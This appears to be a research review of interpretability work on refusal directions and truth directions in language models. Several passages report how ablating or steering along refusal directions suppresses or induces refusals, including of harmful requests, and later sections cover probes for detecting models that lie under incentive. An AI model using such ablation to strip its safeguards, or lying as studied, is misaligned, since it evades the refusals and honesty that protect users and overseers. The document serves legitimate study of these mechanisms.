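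Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common interventions, including shifts along a difference in means, move activations outside their natural range. They call the change harmless when it doesn't affect later layers and pernicious when it activates hidden pathways. Whether a change is harmless depends partly on the claim, since a vector that works through a hidden pathway may be good for steering but misleading as evidence of how the model normally refuses.

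Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often this problem arises in an optimised search. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and designed the pathways to stay inactive on every test prompt. They then trained a direction so that swapping the component along it between prompts would change the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". When the planted pathways were visible in the activity of individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps on the pronoun task worked mostly through those pathways.

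Hidden pathways were much rarer in the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual neurons. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models in the refusal study, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on such activity when the search had to avoid the directions that carried the genuine signal. The search for independent refusal directions works under a similar restriction, because each new direction has to avoid the ones already found. Liu and Chen's result shows that the risk is real, but they did not test refusal, so their figure does not measure how large the risk is for refusal directions.

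Wollschläger and colleagues tested the objection themselves and found that changing only the text of a prompt could weaken an independent direction's presence in the activations. The input can therefore affect the direction, but this result does not show that the direction contributes to refusals of ordinary harmful requests.

They also acknowledge that training all their directions on the same target responses may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The targets were each model's replies when the team intervened with the original difference-in-means direction. Every optimised direction was therefore trained to reproduce an effect that the original already had, so the search was unlikely to find a form of refusal that the original does not affect.

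Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, instead derived their directions from how activations in Llama 3 8B shift during safety fine-tuning. They found one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones for features such as hypothetical narrative and role-playing. Some of the smaller directions strengthen the dominant one and others weaken it, so they do not meet the criterion of representational independence. In this account, the smaller directions matter largely because they affect the dominant one.

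## Whether different kinds of refusal share a direction

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions behind the refusal of harmful requests. Chat models also decline requests that leave out necessary information, ask for something nobody can know, or call for abilities the model lacks. If one direction controls all of these refusals, ablating a direction found on harmful requests should stop the others too. Two 2026 studies computed a separate direction for each kind of refusal. Both found overlap between the directions, but their results suggest different amounts.

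### Eleven sets of prompts

Joad and colleagues built 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks, covering four kinds of refusal:

- **Safety and content policy (six sets):** two general sets of harmful requests, plus hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give.
- **Capability (two sets):** unsupported requests, such as transcribing an audio file, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person with a body and a past.
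- **Underspecification (two sets):** requests too incomplete to answer, and requests with no determinate answer.
- **Over-refusal (one set):** prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that sound similar.

For each set, the team computed the difference in mean activation between 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. All the sets except XSTest share one pool of harmless prompts, so the differences between their directions come from the prompts that call for refusal. The XSTest label is a little misleading because the team used that benchmark's unsafe prompts as the ones that call for refusal. The resulting direction mostly contrasts unsafe requests with safe ones and does not represent mistaken refusals.

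The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Thirty-two prompts per side is a small sample, and *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for comparing directions. But when the team drew new samples of 32 from the same category in Gemma, the directions had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Sampling noise therefore can't explain differences between categories that are much larger than this.

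### How similar the directions are

Joad and colleagues compared 11 refusal directions in Gemma and describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. The cosines for the 55 pairs range from −0.06 to 0.92, with a median of 0.57. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes are nearly the same (0.92), while those for XSTest and incomplete requests are almost orthogonal (−0.06). A clustering algorithm split the directions into two groups, one from the safety sets and XSTest, and the other from the four capability and underspecification sets.

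The source of the prompts also affects these numbers. One general safety set comes from WildGuardMix, while the other comes from CoCoNot, as do all four capability and underspecification sets. The CoCoNot safety direction has cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with the directions from those four sets, but the WildGuardMix safety direction has cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31. The shared harmless prompts come from WildGuardMix, so every CoCoNot direction probably partly reflects the difference in style between the two benchmarks' prompts. That would make the CoCoNot directions look more alike than the refusals are.

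### Steering along each direction

The team then added each direction to the models' activations and tested them on 200 prompts, half of which called for refusal. At the strength used for the main results, all 11 directions had nearly the same effect in Gemma. The model refused 92% to 100% of the prompts that called for refusal, but also 93% to 100% of the benign ones.

At that strength the model refuses almost everything, so any differences between the directions would be hard to see. At a little under a third of that strength, Gemma still refused 91% to 99% of the prompts that called for refusal, but the directions differed on benign prompts. The four capability and underspecification directions made it refuse 38% to 40% of them, compared with 56% to 82% for the other seven. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions' curves differ at moderate strengths and become nearly identical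 only at high strength. The curves do have a similar shape, but the capability and underspecification directions need more strength to reach the same point. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both refusal rates at about 50%, where they started.

The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. The team used a judge model to sort the steered refusals by reason, with 25 prompts for each direction. In Gemma, every refusal from the "humanizing" and unsupported directions cited the model's own limits, and 76% of those from the direction for incomplete requests cited an unclear request. The safety directions mostly produced refusals that cited harm. In one example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it didn't understand. Llama was less consistent,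 and its "humanizing" direction produced safety reasons more often than any other kind.

To check whether the directions reflect topics instead of reasons for refusing, the team rewrote the prompts used to compute some of them, keeping the topic but changing the kind of refusal the prompts were likely to produce. They then recomputed the directions and steered Gemma again on 50 harmful prompts. Rewriting safety prompts as capability requests raised the number of refusals citing the model's limits from 6 to 26. Three rewrites towards safety raised the number citing safety from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance, and two others had no such effect. This is decent evidence that the capability direction represents a reason for refusing, but weak evidence that the other directions do.

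### Ablating one direction, or a mixture

Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. The team ablated a single safety direction and tested Gemma on 47 prompts from each set that it normally refuses. Gemma's refusal rate fell to between 0% and 11% on the sets from WildGuardMix and SORRY-Bench, the source of the hate speech, crime, inappropriate-topic and advice sets. The rate stayed between 34% and 45% on the four capability and underspecification sets.

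Those remaining refusals are evidence that the safety direction does not control every refusal. But Gemma refused all of these prompts before the ablation, so removing the safety direction also stopped more than half of the refusals unrelated to safety. The results for Llama and Qwen were broadly similar, at 11% to 49%, though the team chose the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour, so these figures do not show how much ablation changed the other two models.

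In a second test, the team ablated each of the 11 directions separately, using a common pool of prompts that covered all the sets. They compared the results with those for directions computed from pools that mixed prompts from every set. The table shows the share of normally refused prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Model | Median of the 11 single-set directions | Average of five mixed-pool directions | Figure reported for the mixed pool |
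|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 6.5% | 35.0% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.5% | 37.9% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% | 45.8% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues conclude from the last column that a direction from a mixed pool suppresses refusal broadly, so the different kinds of refusal share a large common component. The detailed results support a weaker conclusion. The last-column figures match each model's best result among several ways of choosing prompts, and the Qwen figure matches a direction computed from WildGuardMix alone. The third column gives the average for pools with three prompts from each set. Mixing still helps in all three models, but results varied a lot between random draws. In Gemma, mixed-pool directions stopped an average of 57% of content-policy refusals but only 16% of capability and underspecification refusals.

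In Gemma, ablating any of the single-set safety directions stopped at most 18% of content-policy refusals, whereas ablating the safety direction in the first test stopped nearly all of them. These results are hard to reconcile unless the effect of ablation depends heavily on how researchers choose the prompts and compute the direction. The 11 directions would not form a refusal cone in Gemma, since ablating any direction in a cone has to stop refusals.

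### How a varied representation can have a single control

A toy model shows how directions that differ this much can still control refusal in the same way. Suppose refusals of kind i produce the activation c + eᵢ, where c is common to all kinds and eᵢ is specific to one. These vectors all have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. Harmless requests produce the activation 0. The model refuses when the component along c is large enough, and eᵢ determines the reason it gives.

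The difference in means for kind i is c + eᵢ, which has length √2, so the cosine between any two kinds is

(c + eᵢ)·(c + eⱼ) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

This is in the range that Joad and colleagues call typical. Adding any of these directions with multiplier a raises the component along c by about 0.71a. Steering with any of them therefore has the same effect on whether the model refuses, while the part specific to each direction changes the wording.

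Ablating the direction for kind i from an activation of kind j leaves half of c in place:

(c + eⱼ) − ½(c + eᵢ) = ½c + eⱼ − ½eᵢ

The model may still refuse, depending on its threshold. If we average the directions for all 11 kinds, the specific parts mostly cancel, leaving c plus a small remainder. Ablating this average removes c completely from every kind of activation. This is one reason to expect a mixed pool to do better. Researchers train truth probes on mixed kinds of statement for a similar reason.

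The toy model therefore fits three of the findings: cosines near 0.5, similar steering effects, and better ablation with a mixed pool. It doesn't explain why most of Gemma's single-set directions failed even on closely related refusals. It also shows that we can infer little about a model's representation from steering alone. The measured outcome is either refusal or compliance, so all directions that raise the chance of refusal will seem to do the same thing. The 11 kinds of refusal in the toy model span 11 dimensions, but refusal rates under steering would reveal only one.

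### Shared and specific features

To look for a common component inside the models, the team used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary entries, called latents, often correspond to recognisable features of the text. For Gemma, the dictionary had 16,384 latents at each layer studied.

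For each of the 11 sets of prompts, Joad and colleagues ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on benign prompts that the model answered, then compared the top 1,000 from each set. At layer 20, about 1,170 latents appeared on at least one list, and 893 appeared on all of them. They describe the shared latents as a reusable core, with a tail of other latents that match particular topics or styles of refusal. Steering Gemma along the average direction of ten top latents also raised refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, while random latents had much weaker effects.

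The overlap probably overstates how much is shared. Only a few latents are active at a time, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely distinguish the two groups. Ten of the sets also share a pool of benign prompts, which makes their rankings more alike. A shared latent can also have different meanings in different sets. GPT-4, which labelled latents from the prompts that activated them most, described one as a response to missing input in the combined data, but as a response to requests for malware and personal information in the crime set. The steering result is better evidence of a common core because it doesn't depend on the length of the lists.

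### Knowledge and safety refusals on matched prompts

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026), Son, Kim and colleagues examined whether knowledge-based refusals, where the model can't know the answer, share a mechanism with refusals on safety grounds. Their comparison controls for wording more tightly. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) had already shown that adding a single direction for unanswerable questions makes models abstain.

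They wrote 213 matched sets of four prompts. In one set, the prompts ask how to find a phone number for a character in a novel, a named resident of the user's building, the Library of Congress, and the building's management office. The model should refuse the first for lack of knowledge and the second for privacy, and answer the other two. The team kept a set only if all six of their models refused and answered as intended. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each that the team had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

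Each direction is the average difference between the refused prompts and their matched controls, so wording they share largely cancels. The cosine between the knowledge and safety directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, between a quarter and halfway through the layers. In two newer models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72.

To measure how much the two directions share, the team took the direction halfway between them as the common direction. Each original direction had a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along it and 0.32 to 0.39 at right angles to it. These figures follow directly from the cosine. For two unit vectors with cosine k,

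common part = √((1 + k)/2)

specific part = √((1 − k)/2)

The common part would be 0.71 even if the two directions were unrelated (k = 0), so 0.92 indicates less similarity than it seems to. The common part accounts for 85% to 90% of each direction's squared length.

The overlap was also lopsided. A probe trained to tell refused safety prompts from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, but a probe trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the common component. The knowledge probe may instead have learned to detect invented names, which the safety prompts don't contain.

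They describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then settles on the reason in its last layers. In the final layer, the shared direction promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". Adding either direction made the models refuse more of the prompts they normally answer, with a strong effect in Llama and a weak one in Gemma. In one example, the parts specific to each direction changed the reason the model gave.

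### Comparing the two answers

The two studies describe similar structures, but Joad and colleagues emphasise how the directions differ, while Son and colleagues emphasise what they share. By the formula above, Joad and colleagues' typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 give a common part of 0.84 to 0.89, not far below 0.92 to 0.95.

Both studies include Gemma 2 9B, where Son and colleagues found a peak cosine of 0.71. The closest comparison in Joad and colleagues' data is between safety requests and requests with no determinate answer. The cosine is 0.72 when both sets come from CoCoNot, but 0.31 when the safety set comes from WildGuardMix. The agreement at about 0.7 may be partly coincidence, because shared style probably inflates the CoCoNot figure and Son and colleagues' figure is the highest across layers. Each number depends on the prompts and the layer, and the matched prompts give the better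 estimate for the kinds of refusal they cover.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that that study leaves out ambiguous requests and that its steering experiments only add directions to prompts that models normally answer. The matched data therefore don't show whether ablating the common direction would stop both kinds of refusal. The best evidence is still from Gemma, where ablating a safety direction stopped more than half, but not all, of the other refusals.

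Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. Both findings fit the idea that different judgements feed into a common refusal step.

Mistaken refusals have a less similar direction to refusals of harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports a cosine similarity of 0.41 between the direction for harmful requests and the average direction for harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. The direction for wrongly refused requests also varied with the task, such as translating a sentence or judging its sentiment. Ablating the harmful-request direction stopped a smaller proportion of mistaken refusals than of refusals of harmful requests.

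The directions for some kinds of refusal may be almost unrelated, as with the safety refusals and instructed refusals that Wang and colleagues compared. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* compared safety directions with directions for political censorship in five models. In four of them, the cosine similarity between the two did not exceed 0.07 at any layer, and ablating the political direction left safety refusals intact.

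## Truth and negation: the two-dimensional truth subspace

Researchers first described refusal with one direction and later found several. Research on truth took a similar path, largely because of negation. A direction that separates true from false statements can fail on statements that contain "not", and can even rank the false ones above the true ones.

### A truth direction on simple statements

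Marks and Tegmark studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", because they wanted to study how the models represent truth, not how much they know. Each dataset follows one template and covers cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, or comparisons of two numbers. Other datasets negate these statements with "not" or join two of them with "and" or "or".

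To find where in the text a model holds information about truth, the team ran it on two prompts that ask whether a statement is true. One statement places Chicago in Canada and the other places Toronto there. The team copied activations one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each copy pushed the answer towards "TRUE". The copies that mattered were at the city's name, the end of the statement (including its full stop), and the last tokens before the answer. The activations at the city's name probably represent the city, and those at the last tokens already hold the answer, so the team looked for a representation of truth at the end of the statement.

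The two main axes of variation separated true from false statements in the 13B and 70B models. Probes also carried over between subjects in those models, with probes trained on number comparisons more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations.

A probe like this might only track how probable text is, since true statements are usually more probable than false ones. Negation can reverse this pattern. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. In the 70B model, the correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for the affirmative city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. Probes trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge, so the models' activations carry information about truth beyond the text's probability.

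The team also tested whether the truth direction affects what the model does. They showed the 13B model Spanish translations, asked it to label each one true or false, and added the direction to the activations at the end of false statements. A score of 0 means this had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The difference in means from the affirmative city statements scored 0.77. Subtracting it from true statements to make the model answer "FALSE" scored 0.90 on the equivalent scale. A logistic regression probe trained on the same data scored only 0.13 and 0.19 on these two tests, though it classified the translations about as well. The two methods' scores were much closer in the 70B model.

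This test used only affirmative translations, so it can't distinguish a direction for truth in general from one for truth in affirmative statements. The results do offer a hint, since the difference in means from affirmative and negated cities together scored slightly higher, at 0.85 and 0.97.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had raised the problem of negation a few months earlier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt a set of probes by Azaria and Mitchell, small neural networks that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They trained the probes on LLaMA 30B's activations for statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of the training data.

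The researchers then negated some of the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. On negated statements about companies, accuracy was 43% to 56%, compared with 72% to 77% on the affirmative ones.

The researchers added the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that only correlates with truth in the training data. That may be right, but the 550 negated statements were among about 16,000 mostly affirmative ones, so a probe could reach a low training error while getting most of the negated statements wrong.

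The scores below 50% are the most informative part of this result. A probe that had lost the signal would be right about half the time, so one that is right 37% of the time still separates true from false but tends to label them backwards.

Marks and Tegmark saw the same thing when they plotted affirmative and negated city statements together at layer 12 of the 13B model. Each group split into true and false, but along axes roughly at right angles to each other. They suggested that the model represents two features. One correlates with truth in both groups. The other correlates with truth for affirmative statements and with falsehood for negated ones, and their example of it is "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two features and will mix them. Training on both groups should reduce the problem,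 and it did improve accuracy, mostly on other negated statements.

### Two directions from four kinds of statement

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a formula. They crossed truth with polarity, which gives four kinds of statement: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, negated and false. Let s be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The average activation for each kind is then

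mean activation = m + s·t_G + s·p·t_P

Here m collects everything that doesn't depend on truth, such as the topic. The general truth direction t_G contributes with the same sign for every true statement. The polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P contributes with opposite signs for affirmative and negated true statements. Both the lengths and the directions of t_G and t_P matter in this formula.

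For affirmative statements p = 1, so the true average minus the false average is 2(t_G + t_P). For negated statements p = −1, and the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). The factor of 2 doesn't affect the direction, so we can drop it and write

t_A = t_G + t_P

t_N = t_G − t_P

With labelled affirmative and negated statements, we can recover t_G as half the sum of t_A and t_N, and t_P as half their difference.

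The running example uses a two-dimensional activation space with m = 0, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5).

| Statement | s | p | s·p | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.5) |
| "Paris is in Germany" | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, −1.5) |
| "Paris is not in Germany" | +1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) |
| "Paris is not in France" | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, 1.5) |

A researcher with only affirmative statements finds t_A = (1, 1.5). This direction scores the true affirmative statement at 1 × 1 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.25 and the false one at −3.25. It scores the true negated statement at 1 × 1 + 1.5 × (−1.5) = −1.25 and the false one at 1.25. The false negated statement scores higher than the true one because, for negated statements, the contribution along t_P has the opposite sign to the contribution along t_G and is larger.

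The reversal is also weaker than the original separation, with a gap of 2.5 between true and false instead of 6.5. This fits Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that accuracy fell from about 82% to around 40%, since a complete swap of the labels would have lowered it to 18%.

Scoring by t_G uses only the first entry, which is 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones. The team found the two-dimensional pattern in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. "Universal" in the title refers to this recurrence across models, so it doesn't imply that t_G works for every kind of truth.

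### Measured values in a small model

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the same quantities in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. He wrote each fact in all four forms and tested the directions on facts he had not used to compute them. The table compares his results with the running example, which has independent normal noise of variance 1 added to each entry.

| | Running example | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
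|---|---|---|
| Cosine of t_A and t_N | −0.385 | −0.415 |
| AUROC of the affirmative axis on affirmative statements | 0.99 | 0.981 |
| AUROC of the affirmative axis on negated statements | 0.16 | 0.079 |
| AUROC of t_G on negated statements | 0.92 | 0.954 |

The cosine alone gives an estimate of how long t_P is compared with t_G. If t_A and t_N are equally long, then t_G and t_P are at right angles and

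cos(t_A, t_N) = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

where the bars denote length. Setting this to −0.415 gives |t_P|² / |t_G|² = 1.415 / 0.585, or about 2.42, so t_P is about 1.56 times as long as t_G. The estimate is rough, since in a real model t_A and t_N need not be equally long. It does mean that the strongest difference between true and false statements, at that layer of that model, lies along the direction that gets negated statements backwards.

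### What t_P stands for

The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, tracks whether the claim underlying a statement is true, even when the statement negates that claim. In the table of four statements, s·p is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", because the underlying claim, that Paris is in France, is true. These sentences differ only in the word "not", so t_P doesn't track negation itself, though its name may suggest that it does. The value s·p is the exclusive-or of "true" and "negated", so it is +1 when exactly one of the two holds and −1 otherwise.

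Polarity is p alone, without s, and it needs its own direction. Bürger and colleagues' formula includes polarity in m.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found all three directions together in Llama 2 7B. Their method grew out of contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without truth labels by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. For each city, they wrote the four forms and summed their activations. The sum cancels any property that is positive in two forms and negative in the other two, but keeps properties that all four share, such as the city and the sentence template. The method then looks for directions along which the sums vary much less than the separate activations.

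With four forms, the three properties s, s·p and p cancel in this way. On cities held out for testing, the strongest direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether the un-negated claim is true, and the third separated affirmative from negated statements. Each direction therefore matched one property cleanly, though it could have matched a blend of properties.

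Schouten and Bloem also report that the three directions are orthogonal, but this is not evidence about the model. The directions are eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, so the method would return orthogonal directions for any data.

It is less clear whether t_P represents the truth of the un-negated claim or something simpler. Marks and Tegmark's "close association" would give the same signs, because Paris is in France and the two words often occur together in text. City data can't separate these readings, but a false statement about strongly associated things could, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". This statement should fall on the negative side if t_P tracks the truth of the claim and on the positive side if it tracks association.

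There is also some evidence that the reversal occurs without negation. Marks and Tegmark found that in the 13B model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, both separate along a common direction. A property such as "the first number is larger" would explain the 13B result, since it holds for true statements in the first template and false statements in the second. So a direction like t_P may appear wherever a change of wording reverses the correlation between truth and some property that is easier to compute.

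### How the balance changes with depth

According to the cosine formula, t_A and t_N point in nearly opposite directions when t_P is much longer than t_G, are perpendicular when t_P and t_G are equally long, and point in nearly the same direction when t_G is much longer. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence across the layers of the 13B model. The direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations in the early layers, then perpendicular to it, and finally aligned with it.

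In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations t_G and t_P each explain across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.09. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. If these shares are proportional to squared lengths, the cosine of the angle between t_A and t_N is about −0.62 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

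From layer 8, a probe trained on affirmative city statements separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative statements. Between layers 4 and 10, the same kind of probe had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, a probe trained only on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones.

Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a passing stage in the model's processing, not a general property of truth directions.

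Bürger and colleagues' choice of layer may partly explain why t_G and t_P look balanced. They looked for the layer where the average true and false activations are far apart relative to the spread within each group. For statements of a single polarity, that distance depends on the length of t_A or t_N. When t_G and t_P are at right angles, both contribute to that length in the same way, so the rule tends to favour layers where both are strong.

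The claim that "truth has two dimensions" is therefore about a particular layer as well as a particular model, though this doesn't make the formula wrong at layer 12. The depth of the crossover also seems to vary. In Vicidomini's 28-layer model, t_P was still longer than t_G at layer 14, where he measured the cosine, while in the 32-layer Llama model they were already equal by layer 12. Even at layer 12, the two shares add up to only about two thirds, so unless t_G and t_P overlap substantially, about a third of the truth-related variance lies outside their plane.

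### How the data set the count

The second dimension appears only when the data contain both affirmative and negated statements. Vicidomini tested this with pairs of affirmative statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". He computed the difference between the two activations in each pair and used singular value decomposition to find the main axis of these differences. On 45 pairs of common facts, scoring by this axis gave an AUROC of 0.938, and adding the next axis gave no improvement (0.931). A linear probe on the whole activation reached 0.989, so the main axis misses some information, but the next axis doesn't contain it.

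When he mixed affirmative and negated pairs and ran the same procedure without labeling the negated pairs, the main axis had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The running example shows why. The true-minus-false difference is (2, 3) for affirmative statements and (2, −3) for negated ones. The squared differences sum to 8 in the first entry and 18 in the second, so a method that looks for the largest differences returns t_P. If t_G were longer than t_P, it would return t_G.

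In the running example, the main axis is (0, 1), which gives "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same score, so treating it as "the truth direction" would be a mistake. Vicidomini calls it the polarity direction, but his definition makes it proportional to t_A − t_N, so it tracks whether the un-negated claim is true.

The design also limits how many dimensions a researcher can find. Once we add a term for polarity itself, the formula has four vectors (m, t_G, t_P and the polarity vector) to match four averages. It can fit any four averages exactly, so a fit on one set of facts is no evidence for the model. The formula is informative only if the same t_G and t_P hold for new topics and neither is negligible.

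This design can likewise yield at most two dimensions for truth, because it compares only two true-minus-false differences, one for each polarity. Adding another yes/no attribute, such as whether the statement is in English or French, would give four differences and up to four dimensions. The count of two therefore applies to truth with respect to negation.

### Detecting lies with the general direction

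Bürger and colleagues' practical aim was to detect lies, which they define as "knowingly outputting false statements". Their classifier is called TTPD, for "training of truth and polarity direction". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, restate it as an algorithm:

1. Subtract the average activation from every activation.
2. Find the truth direction by least squares, as the weighted sum of entries that best predicts s.
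3. Train a logistic regression on the polarity labels to find a polarity direction.
4. Score every activation along both directions, and train a final classifier on the two scores.

The polarity direction in this recipe separates affirmative from negated statements, so it corresponds to p, not t_P. The recipe has no step for finding t_P. If the training data contain all four kinds of statement in equal numbers, s·p is uncorrelated with s. Least squares in the running example then returns (1, 0), which is t_G with no t_P component.

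The team trained the classifier on short factual statements, affirmative and negated, and tested it on lies that a model told in conversation, using 52 scenarios from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2024). That paper counts an output as a lie if the model states something false when it has an incentive to, despite demonstrably "knowing" the truth.

Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy on these scenarios, the same as on simple statements. They have also reported 95%, compared with 79% for a logistic regression probe and 73% for contrast-consistent search. With 52 scenarios, the standard error of a score near 94% is about 3 percentage points, so the difference between 94% and 95% is within sampling error. The lead over logistic regression is about eight scenarios. Their abstract on the conference website gives only 82% for real-world lies, which suggests that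 the result depends on the version of the classifier or on how they scored it.

This test shows that t_G, computed from simple statements of both polarities, still works when the model itself produces the falsehood after a preamble that sets up the lie. It doesn't show that t_P, the second dimension, matters in conversation. However, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions carry over well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

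### Is t_G a basic feature or a mixture?

In an online discussion of the paper, Kieron Kretschmar asked whether t_G is an elementary feature that the model uses or a combination of narrower ones. One of his examples was a feature that combines "is true" with "is French". A probe built on such a mixture could fail when the text changes language.

The language of a dataset could affect the measured truth direction in the same way negation does. Let f be +1 for French statements and −1 for English ones, and suppose the model also represents s·f along some vector e. In an all-English dataset, s·f always equals −s, so the measured truth direction is t_G − e, and the two parts can't be separated using that data. In French, truth would lie along t_G + e. If e were longer than t_G and at right angles to it, a probe trained on English would rank false French statements above true ones, just as t_A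 does with negated statements.

Lennart Bürger replied that the team can't rule this out, since nobody can test every possible change in the data. His evidence against it is that t_G transfers reasonably well. The team learned it from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, and it still worked on new topics, new types of statement, the lie scenarios, and inputs whose last token was something else, such as an exclamation mark. He considered the lie scenarios the most demanding test, and agreed that it would take many more tests to be confident that t_G is elementary, "if something like that even exists".

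His evidence is good, but each test can rule out only a mixture of truth with the attribute it varies. The exclamation mark test counts against a feature that combines truth with a full stop, and the new topics count against one tied to cities, but neither shows whether the feature works in French. Similarly, the affirmative-only probes of 2023 looked like general truth probes as long as researchers varied the topic but not the polarity.

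## Truth across kinds of statement and kinds of lie

Researchers found the two-dimensional truth subspace using short factual statements that differ in topic and polarity. Later studies also covered arithmetic, fiction, ethics, answers a model wrote itself, and lies told to please a user. Probes trained on one kind of material often fail on another, as probes trained on affirmative statements did on negated ones. Some researchers conclude that a model has many separate representations of truth. Others think it also has a general one, which probes trained on narrow data miss.

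### Probes that fail on other tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. The models being probed wrote the answers, and another model judged whether each answer was correct. The probes were trained to predict that judgement from the activation at the end of the answer. The main results are from Qwen 2.5 7B.

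Probes transferred between the general-knowledge sets, but biology and mathematics were exceptions. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). The team also trained sparse probes, which give most entries of the activation a weight of zero. For most pairs of tasks, the entries used by the two probes overlapped by less than 15%. A probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than that task's own probe. The team concludes that models probably have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

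Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found even lower cosines between directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions, all below 0.15 in absolute value in two small models. They computed each direction from only 50 questions, and their signal-to-noise figures suggest that the small sample alone would roughly halve the cosines, so the true values could be as high as 0.3. The direction from science questions still worked on related school subjects, but not on misconceptions.

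In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the more hopeful conclusion that more capable models have more consistent truth directions. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics in eight Llama models and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four each in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B.

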